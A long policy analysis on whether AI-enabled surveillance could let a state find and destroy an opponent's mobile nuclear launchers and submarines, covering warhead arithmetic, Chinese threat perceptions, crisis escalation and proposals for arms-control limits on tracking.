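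The assumptions behind these numbers favour the attacker. CSIS assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and that China doesn't launch on warning. It takes the chances of detection from Wu's study, so its model estimates what would follow from a given level of tracking but doesn't test whether the United States could achieve it. CSIS also leaves out China's submarines, because it expects them to stay in bastions from which their missiles cannot reach most of the United States.

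The silos may still help because attacking them would use up American warheads, a benefit that doesn't show up in a count of survivors. Suppose the United States has 1,750 warheads deployed and keeps half in reserve against Russia, as CSIS assumes. Firing two at each of 350 silos would use 700 of the remaining 875, leaving enough to cover about 11 moving launchers at Li's rate of 16 warheads each. The United States could bring more warheads out of storage, but that would take months or longer. CSIS likewise concludes that such an attack would use too many warheads, and that conventional cruise missiles could not make up the difference because the silo fields are too far inland.

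Russia has far more warheads to retaliate with than China. *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?*, an older Rethink Priorities paper, estimates that roughly 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads and 990 to 1,500 American ones would survive. If better tracking let an attacker destroy nine tenths of those Russian warheads, at least 45 would remain, more than China has left in the CSIS calculation.

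### Missile defence and the last few warheads

With missile defence, an attacker can manage with less thorough tracking, because its interceptors can try to stop the few weapons that survive the first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of a hit, according to Pimpale. The table assumes that these chances are independent, that the interceptors are divided as evenly as possible among the incoming missiles, and that the missiles carry no decoys.

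| Warheads fired in retaliation (illustrative) | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | almost 0 | over 99% |
| 15 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 30 | 10 | about 3 in a million |

Tracking and missile defence reinforce each other. Interceptors that are nearly useless against 30 warheads could stop almost every attack with five. But missiles can release decoys that look like warheads on radar. If each of the five warheads travelled with nine decoys, the 44 interceptors would face 50 objects. Between two and three warheads would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all five would be about 3 per cent.

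A bigger missile defence would be very expensive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A state could also retaliate with weapons that missile defences can't reach, such as Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo.

It is much harder to say how few warheads are enough to deter. American Affairs, a policy journal, published an illustrative calculation in which China fires 50 warheads of 300 kilotons each and the United States intercepts 20 per cent. Each of the 40 that arrive kills about 200,000 people and seriously injures 400,000 more, for a total of 8 million immediate deaths. That total is probably somewhat high, since the last few warheads would have to hit smaller cities. At the same rate, the ten warheads that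 get through in the table's last row would kill 2 million people.

Most academics who study deterrence think that no political goal would be worth such losses, so they see little gain in destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal instead of 50. American policy has long aimed instead for *damage limitation*, which means destroying as many of the opponent's weapons as possible even if some survive. Winter-Levy writes that its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Glaser and Fetter (2016) argue that the United States should give up damage limitation against China, and treat it as fundamentally different from deterrence.

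The supporters are right that 18 cities matter enormously once a nuclear war has started, but that gives leaders a reason to strike first only if they already expect war. Better tracking is therefore most dangerous in a severe crisis, when a leader might compare a first strike that leaves the enemy ten warheads with waiting to be attacked by hundreds.

### The case that a large AI lead could break deterrence

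Pimpale argues that the cost of countering nuclear forces has so far protected them more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defending against missiles is hopeless. An attacker whose interceptors cost $100,000 could buy enough of them. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military equipment expensive, and cut its cost by a factor of ten. The country with the lead could then afford huge radar and laser constellations, underwater drones and perhaps 100,000 interceptors in space. Pimpale estimates that the country would need two to five years to build all this after gaining a sufficient lead.

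Pimpale thinks more accurate weapons would also weaken the taboo. If missiles landed within metres of their targets, an attacker could use very small warheads and might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

Judging by Pimpale's own figures, a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to fall by about two thirds to four fifths. That is possible, since some parts are expensive mainly because of testing and small production runs. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, while its components may cost only a few thousand.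 But even a tenfold cut would only bring the price of the interceptor down from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

The plan also relies on satellites to find submarines from their wakes or with lasers, but there is no public evidence that either method works reliably against submarines at patrol speed and depth. More satellites would not help if a submarine left no pattern for them to detect.

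*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers faster science instead of cheaper equipment. In its scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. Before the last of the new Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, the science would be 50 years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired.

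They offer this as a thought experiment rather than a forecast, but describe one way it could happen. AI might help discover materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which would make it practical to put very sensitive magnetometers on large numbers of drones. They also suggest that AI could work out technical secrets from the underlying physics, without spying. For example, British intelligence discovered an important encryption method and kept it secret, but academics later discovered it independently. An AI might similarly rediscover a secret way to detect submarines.

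The effect of a century of progress depends on how much is left to discover. Suppose better processing normally gains 2 decibels a decade. A century of progress would then add 20 decibels and raise the detection range against a modern American submarine from 0.18 to 1.8 kilometres under spherical spreading. Covering a million square kilometres would take about 100,000 fixed sensors, down from 10 million. If the normal gain were 5 decibels a decade, the range would reach 57 kilometres, and about 100 sensors would be enough. Sanchez's estimates of what physics allows make the 5-decibel case look very unlikely, since no algorithm can remove all the sea's noise.

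### The case that deterrence would hold

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue the opposite in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and in their 80,000 Hours interview. They argue that even if AI advances quickly, an attacker has to solve every part of the problem at once, can't rehearse the whole attack, and faces opponents who will respond. Many of the responses, such as nets over roads, decoys and faster launchers, are simple and don't require an AI as good as the attacker's.

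Lalwani also asks how a president would react if an AI system reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with "100% certainty". The president would have to decide whether to believe it and then whether to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons because of it. This is a strong objection, since even a correct system would have no record of successful disarming strikes behind it. Winter-Levy's historical example is that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly. This is weaker evidence because the United States had very few bombs in the first years of that monopoly, so a strike would have been far less decisive.

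Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, respond to a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could find an opponent's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They doubt it because nuclear weapons are simple, unnetworked devices, and because physics limits how much sound can be recovered from a churning sea. The argument from physics is stronger, since simplicity may protect the weapons from hackers but doesn't hide them. Goldstein and Salib say that the most common mistake about AI is to underestimate it, and the second most common is to assume it can do anything. They remain unsure and call for more sophisticated analysis than their own.

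Edward Geist's *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (RAND, 2025) offers a preliminary framework for identifying limits that would apply to any AI. Geist argues that parts of the tracking problem may take too much computation even for extremely advanced systems, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Missing information is the firmer limit. If a launcher crew rolls a die to choose one of six tunnels and no sensor observes the choice, even the most intelligent possible AI has only a one-in-six chance of guessing it.

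### What faster research can speed up

| Limit | Example | How much faster AI research could help |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Picking faint sounds out of noise | A lot, perhaps within months |
| Sensor design | Lighter radars, better magnetometers | Considerably, but prototypes need trials |
| Production and deployment | Thousands of satellites or seabed sensors | Less, because factories, launches and ships take time |
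| Secret testing | Checking that the whole attack would work | Very little |
| Physics | Sound weakening with distance | Not at all, though AI might find another method |

The top row is changing very fast. When Pimpale wrote the longer article in 2026, AI could complete hour-long tasks with 80 per cent accuracy on a benchmark from the evaluator METR, and the length of the tasks it could handle had been growing exponentially. Pruet and colleagues think there is a growing case that AI will substantially advance science, although they note that very few studies have measured the effect. Forecasts that assume slow improvement in sonar or recognition software are therefore hard to defend.

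Hardware has not kept up with this pace. The Orca underwater drone is about five years late, and the first American satellites for tracking aircraft will not enter service until 2028. Suppose a new undersea network takes four years to design, two to test and four to build and install. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4, and even if design takes no time, the total is still six years. Pimpale accepts that research eventually has to wait for experiments, however capable the AI is. AI could also speed up testing and manufacturing, but sea trials that run through a winter would still take months.

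Testing is the hardest problem for an attacker. A navy can check some of its tracking in peacetime, such as by comparing its tracks with satellite images of submarines returning to port. But even if it followed 20 patrols in a row without losing track of the submarine, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. To be confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, it would need to follow about 300 patrols without a failure. That would take 60 years against a fleet that makes five patrols a year, and the tests would not cover any decoys the fleet was saving for a war.

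The greatest danger would come from an advance that spread faster than opponents could adapt to it. Winter-Levy calls the result a window of vulnerability, and points out that a country could secretly improve the software that analyses its existing intelligence. Thousands of new satellites or seabed sensors would be much easier to notice. The secret improvement would be most useful against forces that sensors already observe fairly often, such as a few launchers in a small country or noisy submarines near a hostile coast. To find quiet submarines in the open ocean, the attacker would first have to build a lot of equipment, and its opponents could start responding during construction.

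## How do nuclear states react when they fear being found?

States that fear their hidden weapons could be found tend to build more of them, spread them out and prepare to fire them sooner. They may do this even if the opponent could not find the weapons, because no government knows exactly how good another country's sensors are. China is the best-documented case. Its military researchers worry about American AI, but this fear is one of several likely reasons for its nuclear build-up.

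### Why beliefs matter

In May and June 2017 the RAND Corporation held three workshops on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. At the second, nuclear specialists and AI researchers discussed whether AI could let a state track and target its opponent's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought it could. Another group, which included an expert on neural networks that learn to produce realistic fakes, disagreed, arguing that the hiding side could use such methods to fool the trackers.

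*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) argues that a system for tracking nuclear forces "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". It adds that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. One possible reason is that the threatened state still has time to act before its opponent finishes the system.

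Suppose a country has 20 launchers, and its opponent actually has a 30 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, 14 would survive. If the country's leaders believe the chance is 90 per cent, they will plan for only two to survive. They have good reason to assume the worst, since they could lose their deterrent if they underrate the sensors.

An attacker can overestimate its ability to destroy a rival's nuclear launchers. If it thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, it will put its chance of destroying them all at 82 per cent. If the true chance for each launcher is 90 per cent, its chance of destroying them all is only 12 per cent.

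Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects beliefs about military AI to go through three stages. At first people trust it too much, and might take more risks in a crisis because they overestimate AI surveillance. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves. With enough experience, their expectations come to match what it can do. Expectations may well become accurate for everyday uses of AI, but nobody gets repeated experience of disarming strikes, so beliefs about them could stay wrong for a long time.

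### Four ways to respond

Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) summarised the workshops' concern that better targeting could lead a threatened state to reconsider whether to acquire more weapons or even strike first.

| Response | How it helps | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build more weapons | More of them survive | The opponent builds more too |
| Disperse them | The attacker has more places to search | It looks like preparation for an attack |
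| Delegate launch authority | Others can retaliate if the leaders die | Someone fires without the leaders' approval |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack lands | A false alarm starts a war |

Bracken expects better tracking to cause arms races because states can compensate by building more weapons, but this quickly becomes expensive. If the opponent's chance of destroying each launcher rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the owner needs twice as many launchers to have the same number left. If it rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the owner needs ten times as many, and launch on warning starts to look cheaper than building them.

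Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. States that fear a very fast war may be drawn to launching on warning or delegating authority. But leaders want to control their own weapons, which gives them a strong reason not to hand too much authority to officers or machines.

### What Chinese researchers fear

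On 23 November 2026, The New York Times published Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, some by military researchers. In these studies, researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

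If AI shortened the decision to strike, it would help the United States hit a moving launcher. Suppose a satellite detects a launcher driving at 40 km/h, and an American missile takes 14 minutes to arrive. If the decision takes 15 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere in about 1,170 square kilometres when the missile lands. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the area is about 340 square kilometres, and the attacker needs about 20 warheads to cover it instead of 71. This advantage applies mostly to a strike improvised during a crisis, because in a planned first strike the president could decide before the last satellite pass, and AI would save little time.

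The review covers what Chinese researchers write, and China's leaders may think differently. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, points out that the review contains no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already find the missiles. Noude adds that, according to the newspaper, the fear could make China less open to limiting its arsenal.

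*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a SIPRI study, describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The report argued that AI could do harm merely by making nuclear retaliation less credible, and that American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased Chinese and Russian concern. It suggested attacking or deceiving the enemy's sensors, and warned that leaders could end up having to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

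Saalman notes that Western writing influences these Chinese analyses, so some of the alarm in Beijing may reflect alarm in the United States. For example, Bracken (2026) writes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI and other technologies provide a new ability to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. This claim goes well beyond the public evidence, but a Chinese planner could reasonably find it frightening.

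China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes a disagreement among Chinese experts themselves over whether drones threaten China's nuclear forces. The Chinese military's newspaper warned in 2021 that drone swarms could make a pre-emptive strike on those forces. Sceptics had argued a year earlier that drones with conventional weapons could not destroy hardened silos, and would struggle to find launchers in mountain caves or cover enough sea to track submarines. One Chinese expert says submarines attract particular interest because China has fewer of them than some other nuclear powers and they perform worse.

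### How much of China's build-up comes from this fear?

China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts. Silos do not depend on concealment, so China may have built them because it had begun to doubt that its mobile launchers could stay hidden, but it may also have had other reasons.

Missile defence may be another reason for China to want a larger arsenal. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) reports a Chinese view that AI could both expose China's launchers and improve American missile defences. A larger arsenal helps against both. According to China Brief, Chinese experts have long feared that accurate conventional weapons could destroy nuclear forces. Beijing may also want a larger arsenal for political reasons, such as status or keeping the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global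 Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says China's motives remain uncertain.

Fear of AI tracking was probably not China's main reason for building the silos. It was already building them by 2021, before today's AI models existed. It also still assigns more warheads to mobile launchers than to silos, which suggests its leaders have not given up on hiding their missiles.

Early warning is more closely connected to the fear of being found, because a missile that leaves before the attack lands no longer has to hide. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles so that it can fire back before they explode. Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* traces the emphasis on speed to at least 2015, when a Chinese government white paper prioritized early warning and rapid response.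 AI has therefore strengthened an existing reason for launching early.

Richter and Tom worry that China is paying too little attention to false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their authors worried mainly about missing a real attack. Chinese engineers are also working on software that combines data from several sensors into one assessment, which could make it harder to tell whether two separate kinds of sensor have detected the same attack.

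Suppose two independent sensors each wrongly report an attack on one day in 1,000. If a state acts only when both report an attack on the same day, it would face a false alarm about once in 2,700 years. If a report from either sensor is enough, it would face one about every 500 days. A system that merges their data could come close to either figure, depending on how well it detects that one sensor has failed.

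People can catch such errors too. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. An officer who saw only one combined verdict would have less information with which to question it.

Some Chinese experts expect AI to help tell real attacks from false alarms, and an article in the military's newspaper used Cold War false alarms to argue against automatic retaliation. Richter and Tom think China probably has no firm rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, but they concede that outsiders can't be very confident about this.

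### Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea

Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. In November 2015 Russian television showed a briefing slide about it, apparently on purpose. Geist and Lohn interpret the weapon as a response to American counterforce weapons and missile defences. At the roughly 100 km/h they mention, a 7,000-kilometre journey would take about three days, which is too slow for a surprise disarming strike but fast enough for retaliation.

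India has prepared for the loss of its leaders. Its government said in a 2003 statement that it had reviewed and approved alternative chains of command for retaliatory nuclear strikes, according to Saalman.

Pakistan has tried to put some of its nuclear weapons on submarines. In January 2017 it tested Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile, and its armed forces said the missile gave the country a credible second-strike capability.

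North Korea has gone furthest towards launching nuclear weapons without a fresh order. A law it adopted in September 2022 requires a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately", under a plan made in advance, if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law may be partly a bluff, since it deters an attack on Kim Jong Un only if other countries believe it.

These are responses to a general fear of attack, and none of them proves that a state was reacting to AI. Horowitz expects vulnerable states such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted by automation, but calls this an open empirical question.

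### How a crisis could get worse

Fear of being found could turn a crisis into a nuclear war in several steps:

1. One side loses confidence that its weapons are safe. A drone may have followed one of its submarines, or a conventional attack may have destroyed nuclear launchers by accident.
2. Its leaders send launchers out of their garrisons, fit warheads to missiles and order more submarines to sea.
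3. The opponent detects this, perhaps because software that watches the garrisons raises an alarm. It cannot tell whether the weapons are leaving to survive an attack or to carry one out.
4. Every launcher that leaves makes a disarming strike harder. If the opponent's leaders already expect war, they have a reason to attack before the rest get away.
5. They put their own forces on alert, and the first side takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. It now has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons.

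The pressure to strike first depends on what leaders expect to happen if they wait. Suppose they rate peace as no loss, suffering a first strike as a loss of 100, and starting the war themselves as a loss of 90, because the opponent would still retaliate. They should wait unless they think an attack is more than 90 per cent likely. If they could find and destroy most of the opponent's weapons, starting the war might mean a loss of only 50, and they would have a reason to strike once they thought an attack was more likely than not. The danger is therefore greatest when both sides can find each other's weapons, or think they can.

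In 1969, after border clashes with the Soviet Union, China's leaders feared a surprise attack. In October many of them left Beijing, and the armed forces, including the small nuclear missile force, went on high alert. The Soviet Union did not attack, and the two governments began border talks that month.

### Why leaders may hold back

Better surveillance can also calm a crisis. The 2018 Tsinghua report argued that when nuclear states distrust each other, better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information about what the other side is doing. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many experts who warn about AI in nuclear command also see potential benefits in more consistent tracking. For example, if an early-warning system reported a Chinese attack while satellites showed China's launchers still in their garrisons,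 an American president would have a good reason to wait. But the same images would also show the United States where to aim, which could frighten Beijing.

An attacker's own doubts are a stronger restraint. Horowitz thinks an attack on mobile launchers could go wrong in so many ways that a state is likely to hesitate. In October 1962, President Kennedy's military advisers told him that an air strike could destroy at most about 90 per cent of the known Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, partly because the remaining missiles might have been fired at American cities.

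A year earlier, during the Berlin crisis, a White House aide had studied a surprise attack on the small Soviet long-range force and thought it had a fair chance of substantial success. Kennedy did not order that attack either. These cases suggest that leaders want much better odds than their planners can offer. They are weaker evidence about a crisis in which both sides fear losing their weapons, because the United States was then far stronger than the Soviet Union and had little reason for that fear.

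## Could agreements limit the tracking of nuclear forces?

Agreements could limit some of the ships, satellites and seabed sensors that countries use to track each other's nuclear forces, but probably not the software. So far, governments have mainly promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Proposals to protect missile submarines from tracking are more than forty years old, and none has become a treaty.

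### Pledges about the launch decision

The best-known pledge came in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* An American defence law for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, but most nuclear-armed states did not support it.

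These pledges apply only to the last step of an attack. A state could use AI to find an opponent's launchers, choose the aim points and recommend a time to strike, and still keep its promise as long as a person gave the order.

The pledges are also hard to check. In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, an interviewer asks Michael Horowitz how meaningful they are when any use of AI in nuclear command is so hard to verify. Surveillance is a little easier to check because other countries can at least see the satellites and ships.

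### Treaties that depended on visibility

Arms treaties have protected surveillance more than they have limited it. In the SALT agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", mostly spy satellites. They also promised not to deliberately conceal weapons in ways that made compliance harder to check.

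Verifying limits on nuclear weapons seems to conflict with hiding the weapons to keep them safe, since a country can't prove that it has only 100 mobile launchers if nobody can find them. The 1991 START treaty made launchers easy to count but not easy to track. Each group of launchers had a home area of at most 5 square kilometres. Up to seven times a year, the other side could ask to see up to a tenth of the force. The crews then had to open the garage roofs and display the launchers for six hours, starting 12 hours after the request. On average, each launcher had to be on display for at most about four hours a year (7 × 0.1 × 6). When the launchers left for the forest, their crews could hide them.

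AI makes it harder to keep counting separate from tracking. For example, pictures of launchers parked in the open are good training data for a recognition model.

New START, which took effect in 2011, kept the bans on interfering with the satellites that checked compliance and on hiding missiles from them. Inspections ended in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so much of the verification had stopped before the treaty expired in February 2026. The expiry removed the two bans as well. Russia can now conceal its launchers more thoroughly. That makes them safer, but American planners will have to guess how many there are and will probably overestimate.

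Rose Gottemoeller led the American team that negotiated New START. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller (2021) expects the nuclear forces of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all to lose their concealment in 20 or 25 years. That looks too early for the quietest submarines. She suggests that nuclear states declare each other's retaliatory forces off limits as targets, exchange more information about them and perhaps limit some technologies. She would also extend the ban on interfering with monitoring to newer kinds of sensor.

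Extending the ban would protect the same satellites that make launchers easier to find. Gottemoeller answers that better sensing also makes agreements easier to check. That is true for counting weapons, which requires only occasional images, but countries could still use the same images for targeting.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | How to check it | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine sanctuaries and restraint near bastions | The owner's own sonar | Navies that hunt far from home, mainly the American one |
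| No trailing of missile submarines | Reports from crews that notice a follower | The same navies |
| A cap on attack submarines | Satellite images of ports and shipyards | The United States |
| Notice of undersea networks | Comparison with the movements of cable ships | States with secret networks |
| Separate nuclear and conventional forces | Satellite images and inspections | China, which mixes them |
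| No AI for tracking nuclear weapons | No reliable way | States that obeyed while others cheated |
| Unilateral statements of intent | Comparison with exercises and spending | Nobody much, since they are easy to withdraw |

### Keeping hunters away from missile submarines

A submarine sanctuary is a sea area that other countries agree to keep their submarine-hunting forces out of. *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (Regehr, 2018) traces the idea to the early 1980s, when proposals named the Gulf of Alaska, the Sea of Okhotsk and the Barents Sea. Each is close enough to one superpower for that country's forces to guard it. In 1983 the Canadian analyst Ron Purver wrote that such limits were becoming more desirable but less feasible.

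Both sides raised the idea of submarine sanctuaries, at different times. American participants did so in unofficial talks with Soviet delegations, according to the Naval Submarine League, an association of American submariners. In a 1987 speech in Murmansk, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed limits on Western submarine hunting in northern waters, with experts from the countries concerned to settle the boundaries.

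Brooks, an American ambassador who once commanded a submarine, summarises the supporters' argument that a state with vulnerable submarines would feel the same pressure to "use or lose" its missiles as a state with vulnerable silos. The comparison is inexact because an attack could destroy silos within minutes, while a navy would probably sink submarines one at a time over weeks. The slower loss would give leaders more time to think, but it could still cause the inadvertent escalation that Posen described.

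A state could use its own sonar to check whether others were complying with its submarine sanctuary, and it would not need to detect every intruder. Suppose foreign attack submarines enter ten times a year, and the state has a 30 per cent chance of detecting each visit. Its chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. If the submarines were very quiet and the chance per visit were only 5 per cent, the chance of detecting at least one would still be 40 per cent. But the state would have to show its recordings to prove a violation, which would reveal how good its sensors are.

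*Partitioning nuclear oceans*, from the University of Illinois arms control programme ACDIS, suggests a stricter version. Each country's missile submarines would patrol in their own zone, where other navies would not trail them, and internationally monitored picket lines around the zones would confirm that no missile submarine crossed. To work, the picket lines would have to detect quiet missile submarines, and any navy that learned how this was done could use the same methods elsewhere.

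In 2009 the physicists Anatoli Diakov of Russia and Frank von Hippel of the United States proposed a trade. The United States would keep its attack submarines out of Russia's side of the Arctic and its missile submarines out of the North Atlantic. Russia's northern missile submarines would stay in the Arctic, away from the American East Coast. Both countries would gain warning time. An attack submarine kept 1,000 kilometres away, for example, would take about 27 hours to arrive if it travelled at 37 km/h, and it would be noisier on the way.

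The main reason these ideas have not advanced is that the US Navy wants to be able to threaten missile submarines. During the Cold War, supporters of this policy argued that the threat would press the Soviet Union to end a conventional war and would tie up Soviet attack submarines in defending the missile submarines (Federation of American Scientists, 1986). American guidance from 2018, which Regehr quotes, still gave attack submarines the main role of holding "the adversary's strategic assets at risk from the undersea".

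China has asked the United States and its allies not to threaten its missile submarines, but a former American naval intelligence official told Congress that the navy should trail every Chinese missile submarine on patrol closely enough to sink it if it tried to launch. Regehr thinks the real purpose of trailing is to keep open the option of an American first strike. A navy could have both aims, since a submarine close enough to stop a launch is also close enough to attack first.

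Another proposal from the 1980s would allow a navy no more than two or three attack submarines for each of its opponent's missile submarines. According to Regehr, planners have assumed that tracking one missile submarine takes five attack submarines, so a navy under this cap could not track them all at once. The United States has about 50 attack submarines, or 2.6 for each of the 19 Russian and Chinese missile submarines, so it would already meet a cap of three that counted both countries' boats together. The cap would also not cover underwater drones, which may do more of the tracking in future. Drones would be harder to count than attack submarines, because a navy can store small drones in any warehouse, while satellite images show attack submarines being built.

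### Undersea networks and mixed forces

Countries could tell each other where they have placed listening networks on the seabed. Gottemoeller's information exchanges could include these locations, though she does not mention them. Analysts in the 1980s wanted to go further and confine seabed detectors to areas near their owners' coasts. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond 12 miles from shore but does not restrict sensors.

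Confining each country's sensors to its own coastal waters would favour Russia and China, which mostly need to protect submarines close to home. The United States would lose more, because it has long listened for submarines from far beyond its own coasts. Requiring countries only to notify each other of their sensors would restrict them less but also provide less reassurance. For example, Britain has already announced Atlantic Net, but Russia still does not know how well it works.

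Separating nuclear from conventional forces would make a conventional attack less likely to hit nuclear weapons by accident. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends making cyber and space systems more resilient, partly to reduce the risks of entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces. Acton's *Reimagining Arms Control* proposes keep-out zones around high-altitude satellites. Other countries could check compliance with telescopes and radar, which makes the zones one of the more practical ideas.

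Nuclear and conventional missiles are harder to separate. China would have to put its nuclear and conventional DF-26 launchers at different bases, and might lose whatever protection it gets from mixing them. The nuclear launchers would also become easier to find.

Unilateral statements avoid long negotiations. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev separately announced that they would take tactical nuclear weapons off ships and attack submarines, and Regehr says that American and Russian attack submarines have not carried them since. A promise not to track missile submarines would be harder to believe, because trailing a submarine leaves little evidence and American guidance has called for tracking them.

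### Limiting AI itself

A treaty could ban using AI to track nuclear weapons, but inspectors would have very little to inspect. A country can copy a recognition model to another computer in minutes. A model that finds lorries for a mapping agency may need only a few more training images to find launchers. Gottemoeller accepts that traditional limits on hardware are not enough for technologies that depend so much on software.

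*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) suggests that efforts to verify limits on AI can learn from nuclear inspections. It recommends preparing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. This could help verify limits on the largest models, which take huge data centres to train, but a model that recognises launchers can be small enough to train on a few chips in an ordinary office.

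Limiting the number of satellites would be easier to check, and it would still work if the software improved. If one of twenty evenly spaced radar satellites passes over a launcher every 24 minutes, cutting the number to ten would lengthen the gap to 48 minutes. The launcher could then travel twice as far between passes, so the area it could be in would be four times as large. But private companies own many of these satellites and sell pictures to insurers and rescue services as well as armed forces. The companies and their customers would have little reason to accept a cap.

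### What the 2026 initiatives cover

None of the main initiatives of 2026 has produced a limit on surveillance.

At their September summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to keep talking about AI. The US government said the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). By 12 November the governments were developing a channel for serious incidents involving their most advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Lonergan calls these confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they include no enforcement or verification. The channel might help if an AI system attacked a network by mistake, but it would not stop a navy from deliberately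 tracking submarines.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes more specific proposals that American and Chinese experts had published in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* earlier in September, before the summit. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command by itself, and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. A hotline would also be no help if one side refused to answer, as Chinese officials did when Americans called during the 2023 spy balloon incident.

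The proposals that AsiaOne describes put no limit on searching for launchers or submarines. Jiang's separate brief, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, comes closer by calling for research into how commercial satellite constellations shift the balance of power, though that is still far from a limit.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has started a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that both China and the United States might accept. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for agreements to remain useful for years. The project's stated aims could cover surveillance but do not mention it.

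In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument about AI in nuclear command and call the Biden–Xi statement a valuable first step. They also say that the Pentagon is concentrating on using AI for work such as planning and intelligence analysis, with nuclear operations a lower priority. The statement does not cover intelligence analysis, which is the use that matters most for finding hidden weapons.

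### The case for keeping the ability to track

To defend themselves, countries need many of the same sensors that can track nuclear forces. A ban on sensor networks like Atlantic Net, for example, could leave Britain's missile submarines less safe from Russian attack submarines. Navies also need to find submarines that threaten cargo ships and undersea cables.

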